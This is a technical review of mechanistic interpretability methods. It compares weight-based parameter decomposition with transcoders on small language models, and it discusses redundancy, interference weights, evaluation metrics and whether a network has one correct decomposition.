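A researcher will conclude that both parts matter after removing one at a time, but that neither matters after removing both at once to check whether the rest of the network is enough.

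This happens in trained networks too. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), Turner, Wu and Batson examined a transcoder latent that is active on line breaks in code. The largest positive weights into this latent came from token positions, as if it depended on how far into the text the model was. But position information reached the latent by two routes, one direct and one through attention, and changes in one contribution almost exactly offset changes in the other. Their sum stayed nearly constant, at most about 30% of the level needed to activate the latent. Examining only one route would have led to a badly mistaken view of the role of position.

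The result also depends on what "remove" means. If $a$ is 2 on almost every input, then freezing A at its average changes nothing, while setting it to zero changes the output from 3 to 1. Bushnaq and colleagues say an advantage of their method is that ablating weights doesn't require choosing a replacement value for an activation. I think this is only partly true, because deleting a weight component has the same effect as setting its contribution to zero.

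### Parts that can replace each other

Now suppose the output is $\min(1, a + b)$, with $a = b = 1$. Removing both parts gives 0, but removing either one leaves the output at 1, so removing one part at a time would make both look unimportant. There are two smallest sufficient sets, {A} and {B}, and we have no reason to prefer one over the other.

The best-known case involves attention heads. When Wang and colleagues mapped the "Mary" circuit in 2022, they disabled the heads that copy the name to the output. Other heads, which had contributed little until then, took over much of the copying. Wang and colleagues called these backup heads.

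Backup heads are harder to classify than the example with $\min(1, a + b)$, because they behave differently once the main heads are gone. A list of the components the network uses on an ordinary run would leave them out, but a list of those one would have to remove to destroy the behaviour would include them. Both lists are reasonable answers to which heads produce "Mary", though somebody who wants to delete the behaviour from a model needs the second.

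### Many small contributions

A part's contribution can also be too small to notice alone. Suppose an output of 10 is the sum of one contribution of 4, two contributions of 1, and 400 contributions of 0.01. Dropping every contribution below 0.02 leaves three parts that produce only 6 of the 10, while keeping everything leaves 403 parts to explain.

The important subcomponents in the decomposition of the 67-million-parameter language model leave out many small contributions that the model needs for its full performance. The number of subcomponents in use also depends on the cut-off. Bushnaq and colleagues count 9,972 with an average importance above one millionth, but between 6,500 and 7,000 that are active at least once per million tokens.

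They acknowledge that their method treats importance as largely yes-or-no, when it is really a continuous scale. They suggest training a function that predicts, for each subcomponent, how detailed a description must be before it should include that subcomponent. Researchers would then get a series of sets, from a small, rough one to a large one that fully restores the model's performance. A series seems to represent importance more faithfully than a single set, but researchers would still have to decide which set to use.

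### Combining the sets from different inputs

Researchers want to combine sets of components that each explain one input into an account of a behaviour, and eventually of the whole model. But these sets may not work when combined, even if each works alone.

Take a layer with one weight, which doubles its input. We could split this weight as

$$2 = 2 + 2 - 2$$

and declare that the first piece handles the input 3, the second handles the input 5, and the third is never needed. Each of the first two pieces gives the right answer on its own input. But if we put them together to explain both inputs, the layer multiplies by 4 and turns 3 into 12. The pieces add up to the original weight and we need only one at a time, yet the split tells us nothing about the layer.

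Bushnaq and colleagues describe the same trick for a whole network. One could make up a separate component for each text in the training data, with weights chosen to reproduce the network's output on that text. One more component, supposedly never needed, would make the components' weights add up to the network's weights. The result would be a lookup table that could be built without studying how the network works.

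To rule this out, they require that *every* subset of components that contains the important ones reproduces the output. In the doubling example, the first two pieces together include everything supposedly important for the input 3, but they give 12 instead of 6, so the split fails. In the cancellation example, the rule makes both A and B important, because keeping only one of them changes the output.

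If a decomposition satisfies this rule, we can safely combine explanations. Let $S_1$ be the components that are important for input $x_1$, and $S_2$ those for $x_2$. The combined set contains all of $S_1$, so

$$f(x_1 \mid S_1 \cup S_2) \approx f(x_1 \mid S_1)$$

and the same is true for $x_2$. A looser rule, which only requires the output to survive when all the unimportant components are gone at once, doesn't guarantee this. Several earlier methods for finding circuits learned one mask and tested only that mask, and Bushnaq and colleagues think it very unlikely that those circuits would pass the stricter test.

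### What the every-subset rule costs

If 205 of the 9,972 subcomponents are important at a token position, the other 9,767 have $2^{9767}$ subsets, and partial ablations add infinitely many more cases. Nobody can check them all, so the method has to rely on random masks and an adversary that searches for bad ones.

The rule also makes explanations longer, because parts that cancel each other on an input have to stay in the set even though their combined effect is zero. I think keeping them is usually right, since they may not cancel on the next input.

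However, the rule doesn't resolve redundancy. In the example with $\min(1, a + b)$, we can mark either A or B as important and the other as unimportant, and every permitted subset works. We can also give both an importance of 0.5, since two masks between 0.5 and 1 always add up to at least 1. The choice then depends on the penalty for importance. At the start of training, when the exponent is 2, the penalty is $2 \times 0.5^2 = 0.5$ for sharing importance and 1 for choosing one part. At the final exponent of 0.4, the penalty for sharing is about 1.52, while the penalty for choosing one part is still 1 and is now the lower of the two.

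The penalty on frequently used subcomponents complicates the choice further, because it is lower for two subcomponents than for one that is important twice as often. If subcomponents A and B are interchangeable, the description with the lowest penalty would use A on half of the inputs and B on the other half, even though the network itself contains no such division.

Without exceptions, the rule would also reject decompositions that most people would accept, because an unrestricted adversary can add up harmless interference from idle parts. Bushnaq and colleagues want to penalise systematic faults but not this finely tuned noise. Suppose somebody deletes the components that matter only in biology texts, to remove a model's knowledge of biology. The edited model should still work on other texts, and the deletions are very unlikely to line up with the noise in any particular one. If they did,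 the damage would be limited to that text, whereas a systematic fault could affect many unrelated texts.

They therefore suggest a practical standard based on which deletions people would actually make and which inputs the result has to hold for. They also concede that the idle parts are slightly involved in the output, so leaving them out is mostly but not completely faithful to the network.

A longer adversarial search badly damages the current decomposition's output, so it is unclear whether the decomposition is robust enough for combining explanations. One proposal is to concentrate the search on sums of the subcomponents that are important for other inputs. This would directly test the step needed to combine explanations, so it seems a better use of computation than a longer search of the same kind.

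### Grouping the pieces

A mechanism may need several rank-one pieces, perhaps in different matrices, so researchers have to decide which pieces belong together. Bushnaq and colleagues choose the grouping that gives the shortest description of what the network uses. If there are $k$ groups, and group $i$ is in use at $s_i$ token positions and contains $r_i$ pieces, the cost is

$$\sum_i s_i \left(\log_2 k + \alpha\, r_i\right)$$

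A group is in use whenever at least one of its pieces is important. The $\log_2 k$ term is the number of bits needed to identify which group is in use, and the other term penalizes the amount of machinery in that group. The researcher chooses $\alpha$.

Suppose there are 1,024 groups, so naming one takes 10 bits. Two single pieces are each important at 100 positions, 50 of which they share. As separate groups they cost

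$$2 \times 100 \times (10 + \alpha) = 2000 + 200\alpha$$

A merged group would be in use at 150 positions and cost

$$150 \times (10 + 2\alpha) = 1500 + 300\alpha$$

if we ignore the tiny change in $\log_2 k$. Merging is cheaper when $\alpha$ is below 5. If the two pieces were always important at the same positions, merging would be cheaper for any $\alpha$.

The algorithm starts with every piece in its own group and repeatedly merges two groups. It usually picks one of the five or so merges that give the shortest descriptions, with some randomness so that an early choice doesn't commit it to a poor grouping. It continues until only one group is left, then goes back to the point where further merging stopped shortening the description.

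Bushnaq and colleagues didn't tune $\alpha$ carefully and rarely used the groups, because they found most single pieces interpretable. The grouping criterion also measures only how often pieces are important together. If temperature and ice-cream sales always rise together, the pieces that process them could end up in one group even if the network never combines the two.

Grouping afterwards can also conflict with the every-subset rule. If A and B from the cancellation example belong to one component, we can only scale them together, and the output stays at 3 whatever the scale. The component is unimportant on this input, although both pieces are important when we test them separately. The method tests pieces before it groups them, so it may keep more pieces than an explanation using whole components would need. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much this matters in practice, and suggest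 that a future method could form the groups during training.

### When one piece contains several circuits

A rank-one piece can also be too large. Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate this with an existing theoretical construction in which 64 circuits share layers that are 21 neurons wide. Each circuit is a rank-one matrix, and only one is active at a time. The circuits come in groups of eight that either start from or end at exactly the same neurons.

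If two circuits write to the same neurons along the same direction $u$, their matrices add up to

$$u v_1^{T} + u v_2^{T} = u\,(v_1 + v_2)^{T}$$

which is still rank one. The same is true of all eight circuits in a group, so eight pieces can stand in for 64. Each piece would be important whenever any of its eight circuits was active. One piece is in use at a time whether there are eight or 64, so only the penalty on frequently used pieces gives a reason to separate them.

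The merged pieces reproduce the network's output exactly, so accuracy can't show whether eight or 64 is the right number. Deleting a single circuit requires the 64 separate pieces, because deleting a merged piece disables eight circuits. Eight pieces are enough for someone who only wants to know which neurons the network uses.

### Telling useful weights from tolerated noise

Even if we had the right parts, we could still misread the connections between them. Two features in superposition have a connection simply because their directions overlap. Researchers at Anthropic have looked for ways to separate these interference weights from useful ones.

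In their 2025 note, Olah and colleagues consider two definitions of interference in a network's weights. Under the first, the real weights are those that a larger network would learn if it had enough room to keep every feature separate, and any difference between them and the observed weights is interference. Under the second, a connection is interference if removing it doesn't raise the loss. The two definitions can give different results. If the real weight is 1 and the observed weight is 0.8, the missing 0.2 is interference under the first definition, while under the second the connection may simply count as useful.

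Both definitions take a lot of computation to apply. Ten million features have 100 trillion possible connections, and Olah and colleagues worry that large models may eventually need billions of features. Ignoring small weights would take little computation but isn't reliable. Useful weights and interference weights overlapped in size in a toy network they trained to compress 128 features into 16 dimensions while computing a random set of connections between them. Substitutes that need less computation, such as a connection's average effect on its target, looked more promising when judged by how much of the total effect on the loss they captured than by how many useful weights they found.

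Olah and colleagues also doubt that a network's weights are always a sum of the weights for separate mechanisms, as parameter decomposition assumes. Suppose a network has to double two features but has only one dimension for them. It can store the first as a positive number and the second as a negative one, and double both with a single weight of 2. If each feature had its own component of size 2, the components would sum to 4 instead of 2. If each had a component of size 1, neither would be enough alone. The two features could share one component, but Olah and colleagues point out that this is less natural when features share only some weights and need different values for them. I find this the most serious objection to parameter decomposition in this section, because it concerns what the parts are rather than how well a method finds them.

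In 2026, Turner and colleagues looked for interference weights in a real but tiny transformer with one layer and 2.9 million parameters. They rewrote it as direct connections among tokens, positions, transcoder latents and output scores. This made about 331 million connections, because each pair had its own weight instead of sharing the 256 dimensions of the residual stream.

They scored a connection by its effectiveness, which is how much it changes the model's predictions, and its helpfulness, which is how much the loss rises when one removes it. For a connection of weight $w$ to the score of an output token,

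$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\, \mathbb{E}\left[s^2\, p(1 - p)\right]$$

where $s$ is the activation of the source, $p$ is the probability of the output token, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training text. A large weight therefore has little effect if its target is never a plausible next token. With $s = 1$, a weight of 5 to a token with probability 0.0001 has an effectiveness of about 0.001, while a weight of 2 to a token with probability 0.3 has 0.42.

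In one example from Turner and colleagues, the model has to predict "E" after "IN" in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". The largest direct connection from "IN" is to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. That connection is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective ones from "IN", and its small effect makes the predictions worse. When Turner and colleagues sorted the connections by effectiveness instead of weight, "utions" dropped out of the top few and "E" rose to second place.

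Sorting didn't completely separate helpful connections from harmful ones. The most effective connections were nearly all helpful, but the two kinds were mixed in the middle of the range. A single connection also typically helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so its label describes only its average effect over the data.

Removing the least effective connections first cost little at the beginning:

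| Connections kept | Increase in loss |
|---|---|
| 55% | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 0.011 |
| 15% | 0.070 |

Thirty percent of the model's connections is about 99 million, or 34 times as many as the model has parameters. In a random sample of 7,765 connections, nearly half were helpful on average. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 2.4% of all connections would preserve 90% of the total helpfulness and keeping 13.6% would preserve 99%, though these estimates ignore possible interactions between connections that are removed together. So even after we remove the noise, we still have to decide how many small contributions to keep.

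Turner and colleagues suspect that better parts would have sparser connections, and propose judging any new set of parts by how many of its connections one can discard. The test is useful, but calculating helpfulness for every connection required too much compute even in this one-layer model.

### One function spread over two layers

Despite these difficulties, methods have found distributed sets in some cases, including the two-layer version of the toy network in which Braun and colleagues had 50 neurons compute $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for 100 inputs. Each input enters a 1,000-dimensional residual stream along its own fixed random direction, and its output is read along the same direction. Two MLP layers with 25 neurons each lie between the input and the output.

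To see which neurons a function uses, Braun and colleagues multiplied how strongly each neuron reads input $i$ by how strongly it writes to output $i$. A neuron that reads with strength 0.5 and writes with strength 0.8 contributes 0.4. In the trained network, neurons in both layers contributed to the same function.

They then ran APD, the gradient-based method, with 200 components, so that half could go unused. For each function, APD learned a component that used largely the same neurons as the original network, in both layers. The match wasn't exact, nor should it have been, because a neuron's contribution in the full network includes interference from other functions, which a component for a single function should leave out.

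As in the one-layer version, some components also helped compute a second function. Deleting such a component from the one-layer version could cause a large error when that second function's input was active.

APD also split some functions among several components, partly because it keeps a fixed number of components for each batch of inputs. If a batch needs only 300 components but APD keeps 400, training gives the extra 100 part of the computation.

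The experiment shows that a method can find a set that crosses layers without anyone specifying which neurons to group. But the task made this easier than it would be in a language model. Each function had its own input, and the inputs varied independently, so the weights for one function were needed together, often without the weights for other functions.

### One query piece and one key piece across several heads

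The best example in a language model comes from the second attention layer of the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. One of the layer's six heads puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, so researchers would normally call it the previous-token head. Most of the other heads also put considerable attention on that token.

VPD found 15 live pieces in this layer's query matrix and 48 in its key matrix. Each piece reads the residual stream along one direction $v$ but writes a separate vector $u_h$ for each head $h$. Before softmax, the attention score between the current token and an earlier one is then a sum over pairs of pieces:

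$$\text{score}_h = \sum_{c,\,c'} (v_c \cdot x)\,\left(u_{c,h}^{T}\, R_\tau\, u_{c',h}\right)(v_{c'} \cdot x')$$

Here $c$ runs over the query pieces and $c'$ over the key pieces, $x$ and $x'$ are the vectors of the current and earlier tokens, and $\tau$ is the distance between the tokens. The model represents this distance with the rotation matrix $R_\tau$. The middle factor depends only on the weights and the distance, so the researchers could calculate how strongly each pair interacts at every distance and in every head. They used data only to determine whether a pair usually raises or lowers the score.

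Query piece 316 and key piece 329 had the largest weights in their matrices and were important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, respectively. Their interaction was strongest at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones. This pattern was clearest in the previous-token head but also appeared in other heads.

The researchers then deleted query pieces one at a time. Deleting piece 316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while deleting any other query piece made no visible difference. Subtracting only the contribution of the pair 316 and 329 from the attention scores had a similar effect to deleting piece 316. So the pair drives this behaviour in several heads, and describing only the previous-token head would have been incomplete.

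They also compared the directions that different heads read and write to. The read directions were about as similar as chance would predict, or slightly less similar, and the write directions were about as similar as chance would predict, or slightly more. These small differences weakly suggest that the heads collect different information from the previous token, which would let the layer copy more than the 128 dimensions that a single head can carry.

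Bushnaq and colleagues call this one computation distributed across heads, but one could equally call it several computations that share a trigger. If five heads read the same direction $v$, their pieces add up to a single rank-one piece, by the same algebra that merges eight circuits into one. Merging them also reduces the penalty on importance, since one piece that is nearly always important adds a fifth as much to the penalty as five such pieces. Deleting the merged piece then necessarily affects every head. The experiment shows that the heads share a cause, but it can't show that they form a unit, and the comparison of what they read suggests that their effects differ.

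Query piece 316 is also part of another behaviour. Together with key piece 119, which responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks, it directs attention to the last boundary in the text, at different distances in different heads. The grouping algorithm puts each piece in exactly one group, so it would have to either assign piece 316 to only one behaviour or merge the two.

Other sets exist only on some inputs. Query piece 308 responds strongly to most forms of "to be" and similar verbs, but is usually important only after words such as "there" or "it". It needs a matching key piece at the earlier word. One such key piece responds to "it", and another responds most strongly to "there" but also to "here" and "it", so their roles overlap on phrases like "it is". In "there is", the query piece is important at "is" and the key piece at "there". The grouping algorithm only counts pieces that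 are important at the same token position, so it can't detect from this phrase that the two work together.

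## How weight components and sparse directions compare on the same model

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained transcoders on the 67-million-parameter language model that they had split into weight components with VPD, so we can compare the two methods on the same network. A transcoder predicts a layer's output with a few latents from a large dictionary, while VPD keeps the network's own weights and searches for the few rank-one pieces that each input needs. The accuracy comparison, run by VPD's developers, covers only the model's four MLP layers.

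### What counts as one part

When two methods reproduce a network equally well, the length of each explanation depends on both how many parts it needs and how large those parts are. In this model, the residual stream has 768 dimensions and each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons. A latent in an ordinary (per-layer) transcoder has one vector for reading from the stream and one for writing to it, for a total of 1,536 numbers. A first-layer latent in a cross-layer transcoder has one vector for reading and a separate one for writing to each of the four layers, for a total of 3,840. A rank-one piece of an MLP matrix also has 3,840 numbers, 768 for the stream's dimensions and 3,072 for the neurons, but it covers only the step from the stream to the neurons or the step back, so the layer needs pieces of both matrices.

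Bushnaq and colleagues therefore counted in three ways:

- The average number of active parts per module, where a module is one layer's transcoder or one weight matrix.
- The number of active parts that help to reconstruct one MLP layer's output. This includes pieces from both of the layer's matrices, and cross-layer latents from earlier layers.
- The total number of parameters in the active parts.

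Suppose each method uses eight parts per module, which is close to VPD's average of 8.5 per matrix across the whole model. By my arithmetic, the three counts are then:

| Method | Per module | Per MLP output (average) | Parameters in use, all four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoder | 8 | 8 | 49,152 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 8 | 20 | 86,016 |
| VPD | 8 | 16 | 245,760 |

The methods tie on the first count, but on the last one VPD uses five times as much machinery as the per-layer transcoder.

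Even the last count leaves out how the active pieces are selected and how they interact. A transcoder's own read vectors determine which latents are active, whereas VPD needs a separate transformer, larger than the model being studied, to determine which pieces matter. VPD also keeps the layer's original nonlinearity, so the effect of one active piece on a neuron depends on the others, and someone who has listed eight pieces still has to work out how they combine.

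Methods that leave most parts inactive also score better on all three counts. When Bushnaq and colleagues announced the paper, one reader worried that the circuits most worth understanding, such as those behind deception, might be active on a large share of tokens. The reply was that VPD can find parts that are nearly always active, such as the pair behind the previous-token behaviour, but that it would be hard to separate many circuits in one layer if all of them were active on every token.

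### The usual training objectives

In the main comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers at once and measured how much the cross-entropy rose. The transcoders had dictionaries of about 4,000 or 32,000 latents, with between 8 and 64 active. Each method used its usual objective, so the transcoders were trained to reproduce each layer's output, and VPD was trained to preserve the model's final predictions.

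VPD raised cross-entropy less at equal sparsity on all three counts. This is most impressive for the parameter count, where the size of its pieces puts it at a disadvantage.

However, the comparison scored both methods on final predictions, which only VPD was trained for. A transcoder with the usual objective also uses latents to capture details of a layer's output that don't affect later layers. Bushnaq and colleagues concede that this is arguably unfair to the transcoders. VPD was also trained on more data, about 13 billion tokens compared with 500 million for the transcoders. Transcoders may need less data, but the difference makes it harder to attribute VPD's lead to its use of weight components.

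### The same objective for both

To make the comparison fairer, the researchers trained new transcoders on the final predictions. They then had to decide what each transcoder should receive as input when the earlier layers have been replaced too. They tried three set-ups:

- Each transcoder reads the altered stream, including the errors of earlier transcoders.
- Each transcoder reads the clean stream from the original model.
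- Only one layer is replaced at a time.

The table shows the rise in cross-entropy for per-layer transcoders and for VPD:

| Method | Tested in the set-up it trained in | Tested in a different set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on the altered stream | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 |
| Transcoders trained on the clean stream | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained one layer at a time | 0.13–0.19 | 0.56–0.99 |
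| VPD | 0.32–0.42 in all three set-ups | |

VPD does not lead in the middle column. With 16 active latents per layer, for example, transcoders trained and tested on the clean stream raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. But the transcoders did much worse in set-ups they were not trained in, and cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern.

For example, suppose a network's first layer outputs 10 and its second layer adds half of that, for a total of 15. The first transcoder makes an error and outputs 8. A faithful copy of the second layer would add 4, for a total of 12. A second transcoder trained on the altered stream can instead learn to multiply by 7/8, which adds 7 and gives the correct total. This transcoder is more accurate than the faithful copy in that set-up because it compensates for the first transcoder's error, but it doesn't match the real second layer.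 If we put it after the real first layer, it adds 8.75, for a total of 18.75 instead of 15.

Bushnaq and colleagues see VPD's worse score in the middle column as an expected trade-off for faithfulness. I think the transcoders' failures support this view, because a good copy of each layer should work in any of the three set-ups. VPD's stability is weaker evidence, because VPD masked pieces in a random selection of matrices at each training step and so had already trained on cases that resemble all three set-ups. A transcoder trained on a random mixture of the set-ups would be the obvious control, but each transcoder in the paper was trained in only one.

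### What a small rise in loss can hide

A rise of 0.3 in cross-entropy is substantial, because the 67-million-parameter model had already reached the resulting loss after less than a tenth of its training. Researchers call this fraction of training the "pretraining compute recovered".

Loss falls quickly early in training and very slowly later, so a small rise near the end undoes a lot of training. A rise of 0.01 is equivalent to losing the last 18% of the training compute, and the rises of 0.13 to 0.31 under VPD's ablations are equivalent to keeping only 8% to 27% of it.

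Averaging the loss over tokens also hides the damage. If a skill matters on one token in 100, and losing it raises the loss on that token by 5, the average loss rises by only 0.05.

A more common score, often called loss recovered, makes the same results look much better. It measures how much of the gap between a useless model and the original model remains closed. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens equal probability would have a cross-entropy of 10.8. With only VPD's important subcomponents, the loss is 2.94 instead of 2.71, so the score is

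$$\frac{10.8 - 2.94}{10.8 - 2.71} \approx 97\%$$

while the same version of the model recovers about 12% of the training compute. The choice of useless model matters too. Goodfire, the company where VPD's four core contributors work, reports that setting all the model's weight matrices to zero gives a divergence of about 67 from the original predictions. With that as the baseline, the score would be above 99%.

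Few papers report pretraining compute recovered, and the autoencoder's 10% for one layer of GPT-4 dates from 2024. The measure also depends on how long the original model trained. If the model's loss had hardly improved during the last half of training, even a very small rise in loss would reduce the compute recovered to half.

We can roughly apply the same scale to the transcoder comparison. The best clean-stream result, a rise of 0.18, corresponds to between 12% and 27% of the training compute, and a rise of 0.32 corresponds to slightly below 8%. The two sets of tests must differ in some way, because VPD's rise was only 0.23 when the researchers applied the same cut-off to all 24 matrices and not just the MLPs. But in both sets, every method loses most of what the model learned in training.

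### More capacity than the network needs

A larger transcoder dictionary tends to replace broad latents with several narrow ones. To test whether VPD does the same, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times the original number of subcomponents (19,456 to 155,648). They counted a subcomponent as alive if it was active at least once per million tokens.

VPD had between 6,500 and 7,000 live subcomponents in every run, and its accuracy and sparsity barely changed. The researchers say they have seen the same behavior in every model they have decomposed with VPD or its predecessor. The number of live transcoder latents, however, grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary.

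VPD's component count stays flat because of its every-subset rule. If VPD split a mechanism into narrow copies, the masks would switch inactive copies back on and spoil the output. Transcoders have no such constraint because their inactive latents stay off.

I find this the clearest advantage of VPD in the comparison, but it doesn't show that about 7,000 is the right number. The masks penalise splitting but not merging, so eight pieces could still represent 64 circuits at every capacity. Training failures might also leave some extra subcomponents unused.

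The researchers also checked for splitting by comparing the write directions of parts from small and large runs. They counted two parts as a match if their cosine similarity was above 0.5. In the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57% of the live latents had more than one match in the larger one. Only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest VPD run had more than one match in the largest.

This second result is less convincing than it looks. Even when two VPD runs differ only in their random seed, the average similarity between a write direction and its closest counterpart in the other run is 0.48. Many subcomponents may therefore have no match in another run, let alone two. Bushnaq and colleagues say the results are qualitatively similar for thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7, which partly answers the objection.

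### Agreement between training runs

VPD settles on about the same number of parts each time, then, but not on the same parts. Bushnaq and colleagues measured this by training each method with five random seeds. For every part in one run, they found the most similar part in another, and then averaged the similarities:

| Method | Average best match |
|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoder, usual objective | 0.81 |
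| Cross-layer transcoder, usual objective | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoder, final predictions | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, final predictions | 0.35 |
| VPD, read directions | 0.52 |
| VPD, write directions | 0.48 |
| VPD, whole rank-one pieces | 0.28 |

Whole pieces score lower than their individual directions because a piece's similarity score multiplies the similarities of its two directions. If both directions match at 0.5, the pieces match at 0.25. Before training, VPD's directions score about 0.13 and its whole pieces 0.01, so training brings the runs closer together.

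Transcoders with the usual objective are clearly the most repeatable. They lose most of that advantage when trained to match final predictions instead, which suggests that the objective matters at least as much as whether the parts come from activations or weights. A layer's output gives a transcoder thousands of exact targets, while many different internal changes can lead to the same final prediction. But high agreement doesn't prove that the parts are correct, whatever the method.

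### Whether the parts are readable

To compare readability, Bushnaq and colleagues used intruder detection, the odd-one-out test in which guessing is right 20% of the time.

VPD's score depends heavily on when a subcomponent counts as active. If any importance above zero counts, the examples include many tokens on which the subcomponent hardly matters, and the intruder is harder to spot. Counting only importances above 0.1 improved the scores greatly, making them competitive with those of transcoders trained on the usual objective and better than those of transcoders trained on final predictions. The stricter cut-off raises the loss only from 2.94 to 2.95. The comparison still seems fair, because transcoders already discard their weaker latents.

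On this model, VPD avoids the weaknesses of both ways of training a transcoder. The usual objective gives readable latents but worse predictions. Training on final predictions instead improves the predictions but makes the latents less readable.

### Evidence from outside the original team

There seems to be no published independent replication of this comparison. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project, reuses the released VPD decomposition and got better results after restricting fine-tuning to one subcomponent whose label mentioned only German. This is weak evidence that the labels are meaningful, but the project does not compare the decomposition with transcoders.

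The closest thing to an outside check is the comparison of ASPD, VPD and a one-matrix transcoder by Cao and colleagues. With the 0.1 cut-off, VPD's intruder score on GPT-2 Small rose from 0.37 to 0.53, practically the same as the transcoder's 0.54. This fits the original finding. On the two larger models, the cut-off hardly helped:

| Model | VPD | VPD with 0.1 cut-off | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
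| GPT-2 Small | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.60 |

VPD's subcomponents were also more redundant in the larger models. In Gemma, the sets of tokens that activated a pair of VPD subcomponents overlapped by 0.44 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 for a pair of transcoder latents.

Cao and colleagues also added a version of VPD's random-ablation loss to the transcoder. The transcoder's intruder score fell from 0.54 to 0.18 on GPT-2 and from 0.60 to 0.22 on Qwen. This may mean that robustness and readability conflict, or only that the loss doesn't suit transcoders. They still believe that the loss encourages useful properties.

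Both teams had their own method to promote, and earlier comparisons show how much that can affect the results. Shi and colleagues describe two comparisons of transcoders and sparse autoencoders that reached opposite conclusions. The team that introduced these transcoders found them as good as autoencoders or better on GPT-2 Small and two Pythia models. The Gemma Scope project found them strictly worse across six layers of Gemma 2 2B. Both groups said that how the training recipe was tuned was a possible cause.

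Neither Bushnaq and colleagues nor Cao and colleagues included a bilinear decomposition. The 67-million-parameter model's MLP layers use a nonlinearity called GELU, so the exact eigenvector method doesn't apply. A fair three-way test would need a model with bilinear MLPs, on which researchers could also train transcoders and run VPD.

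## Whether a network has one correct decomposition

VPD returns largely different weight components when researchers change only the random seed, which raises the question of whether one correct set exists. Researchers agree that a network has one exact description, its architecture and weights, but they disagree about whether one of the shorter descriptions that a person could understand is correct. Their answers depend partly on what they think the basic parts are.

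### Features as the basic parts

*Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (Sharkey, 2025) traces the field's emphasis on features as "the fundamental unit of neural networks" to a 2020 paper by Chris Olah and others. In its strong form, this view holds that every variable the network computes with is a direction in its activations, and that every such direction has a single meaning a person can understand. If both claims are true, a complete list of these directions would describe the whole network. Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that such a list might let researchers check a model for dangerous features.

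The best argument for this strong feature hypothesis is that researchers keep finding directions that track a recognisable property and, when altered, change the model's behaviour in a sensible way. Networks also have a reason to use directions, since the next layer begins with a linear map and can easily read them. But this evidence supports only the weaker claim that networks represent *some* things as directions. Few people defend the strong version outright, though plans to make AI safe by listing all of a model's features depend on it. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists milder working assumptions: activations encode variables as features, layers combine the features in circuits, and the circuits implement algorithms that people can at least partly understand.

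A network might also do something without representing it anywhere. A chess program that chooses its moves by searching thousands of possible continuations may reliably bring its knights out early, yet contain no variable for doing so, because the habit is a by-product of the search. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made this point about minds, and called such knowledge tacit. If a language model had a tacit tendency to deceive, a complete list of its features could omit that tendency.

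Finding a feature can also leave unexplained how the network computes it. Finding a direction for "this text is in Arabic" shows how later layers get that information, but not whether the network identified the language by its alphabet or its grammar.

A defender can reply that the chess program still computes a score for each position, and that these scores are features too. This reply keeps the first claim but abandons the second, because a score deep in a search, or a counter of how often a loop has run, makes sense only to somebody who already understands the procedure around it. We would have to understand the computation before we could label the features. The circular representation of weekdays, and autoencoder latents that break down into smaller ones, also count against the simplest version of the hypothesis.

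### Mechanisms as the basic parts

Sharkey instead takes mechanisms in the weights as fundamental and defines a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. By this definition, "Arabic" is a feature only if some of the network's weights do something particular when the text is Arabic. The "summer" direction in the ice-cream example would not be a feature, because no weights use it.

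The definition could resolve several problems with sparse dictionaries. If a single mechanism moves every weekday forward by one, the circle of weekdays is one two-dimensional feature rather than seven. Related features would lie close together because the same mechanism has to act on all of them. And a decomposition whose components add up to the network's weights could not leave out any mechanism. Sharkey presents these as theoretical advantages that still need testing.

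In a comment on the essay, Adam Shai replaced "parameter" with "activation" in Sharkey's argument and found that it worked about as well. One could call a circuit of activation directions a mechanism and define features as whatever triggers it. Shai added that people who call features fundamental often mean only the representations that affect the network's behaviour, which makes the two views hard to tell apart. Sharkey answered that parameter decomposition resembles earlier work because it is meant to fix that work's problems, and that he had not claimed it was a new paradigm. He still expects it to make ideas like "feature" and "circuit" less confusing.

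A better answer to Shai is that the weights are the same on every input and have a fixed total, while a dictionary of activations can grow without limit. But a fixed total doesn't determine the parts, because a useless lookup table can have the same total.

If we define features by mechanisms, any doubt about the mechanisms also applies to the features. In the construction where eight weight pieces can replace 64 circuits, the network has either eight features or 64, depending on which set we call the mechanisms.

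Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a typical network doesn't use all of its mechanisms equally on every input, because otherwise it would have no separable parts to find. They call components that pass all their tests strong candidates for the "ground truth" mechanisms, but add in a footnote that this requires accepting that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

### Parts that depend on the question

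Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that the best explanation depends on who wants it and why. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly can use a coarser explanation than someone who has to guarantee its safety. They quote Dmitry's Koan: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." They also cite an extended version that adds that people have to choose what "precision" means.

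Suppose a network computes postage. It starts at 3, adds 4 for a heavy parcel and adds 10 for a foreign address. We could describe it with two features, "heavy" and "foreign", or with four kinds of parcel that cost 3, 7, 13 and 17. The two-feature description matches how the network calculates, but the four-case description is more useful for checking that every kind of parcel gets the right price. If there are only 20 parcels, a list of their prices would also be enough for that check.

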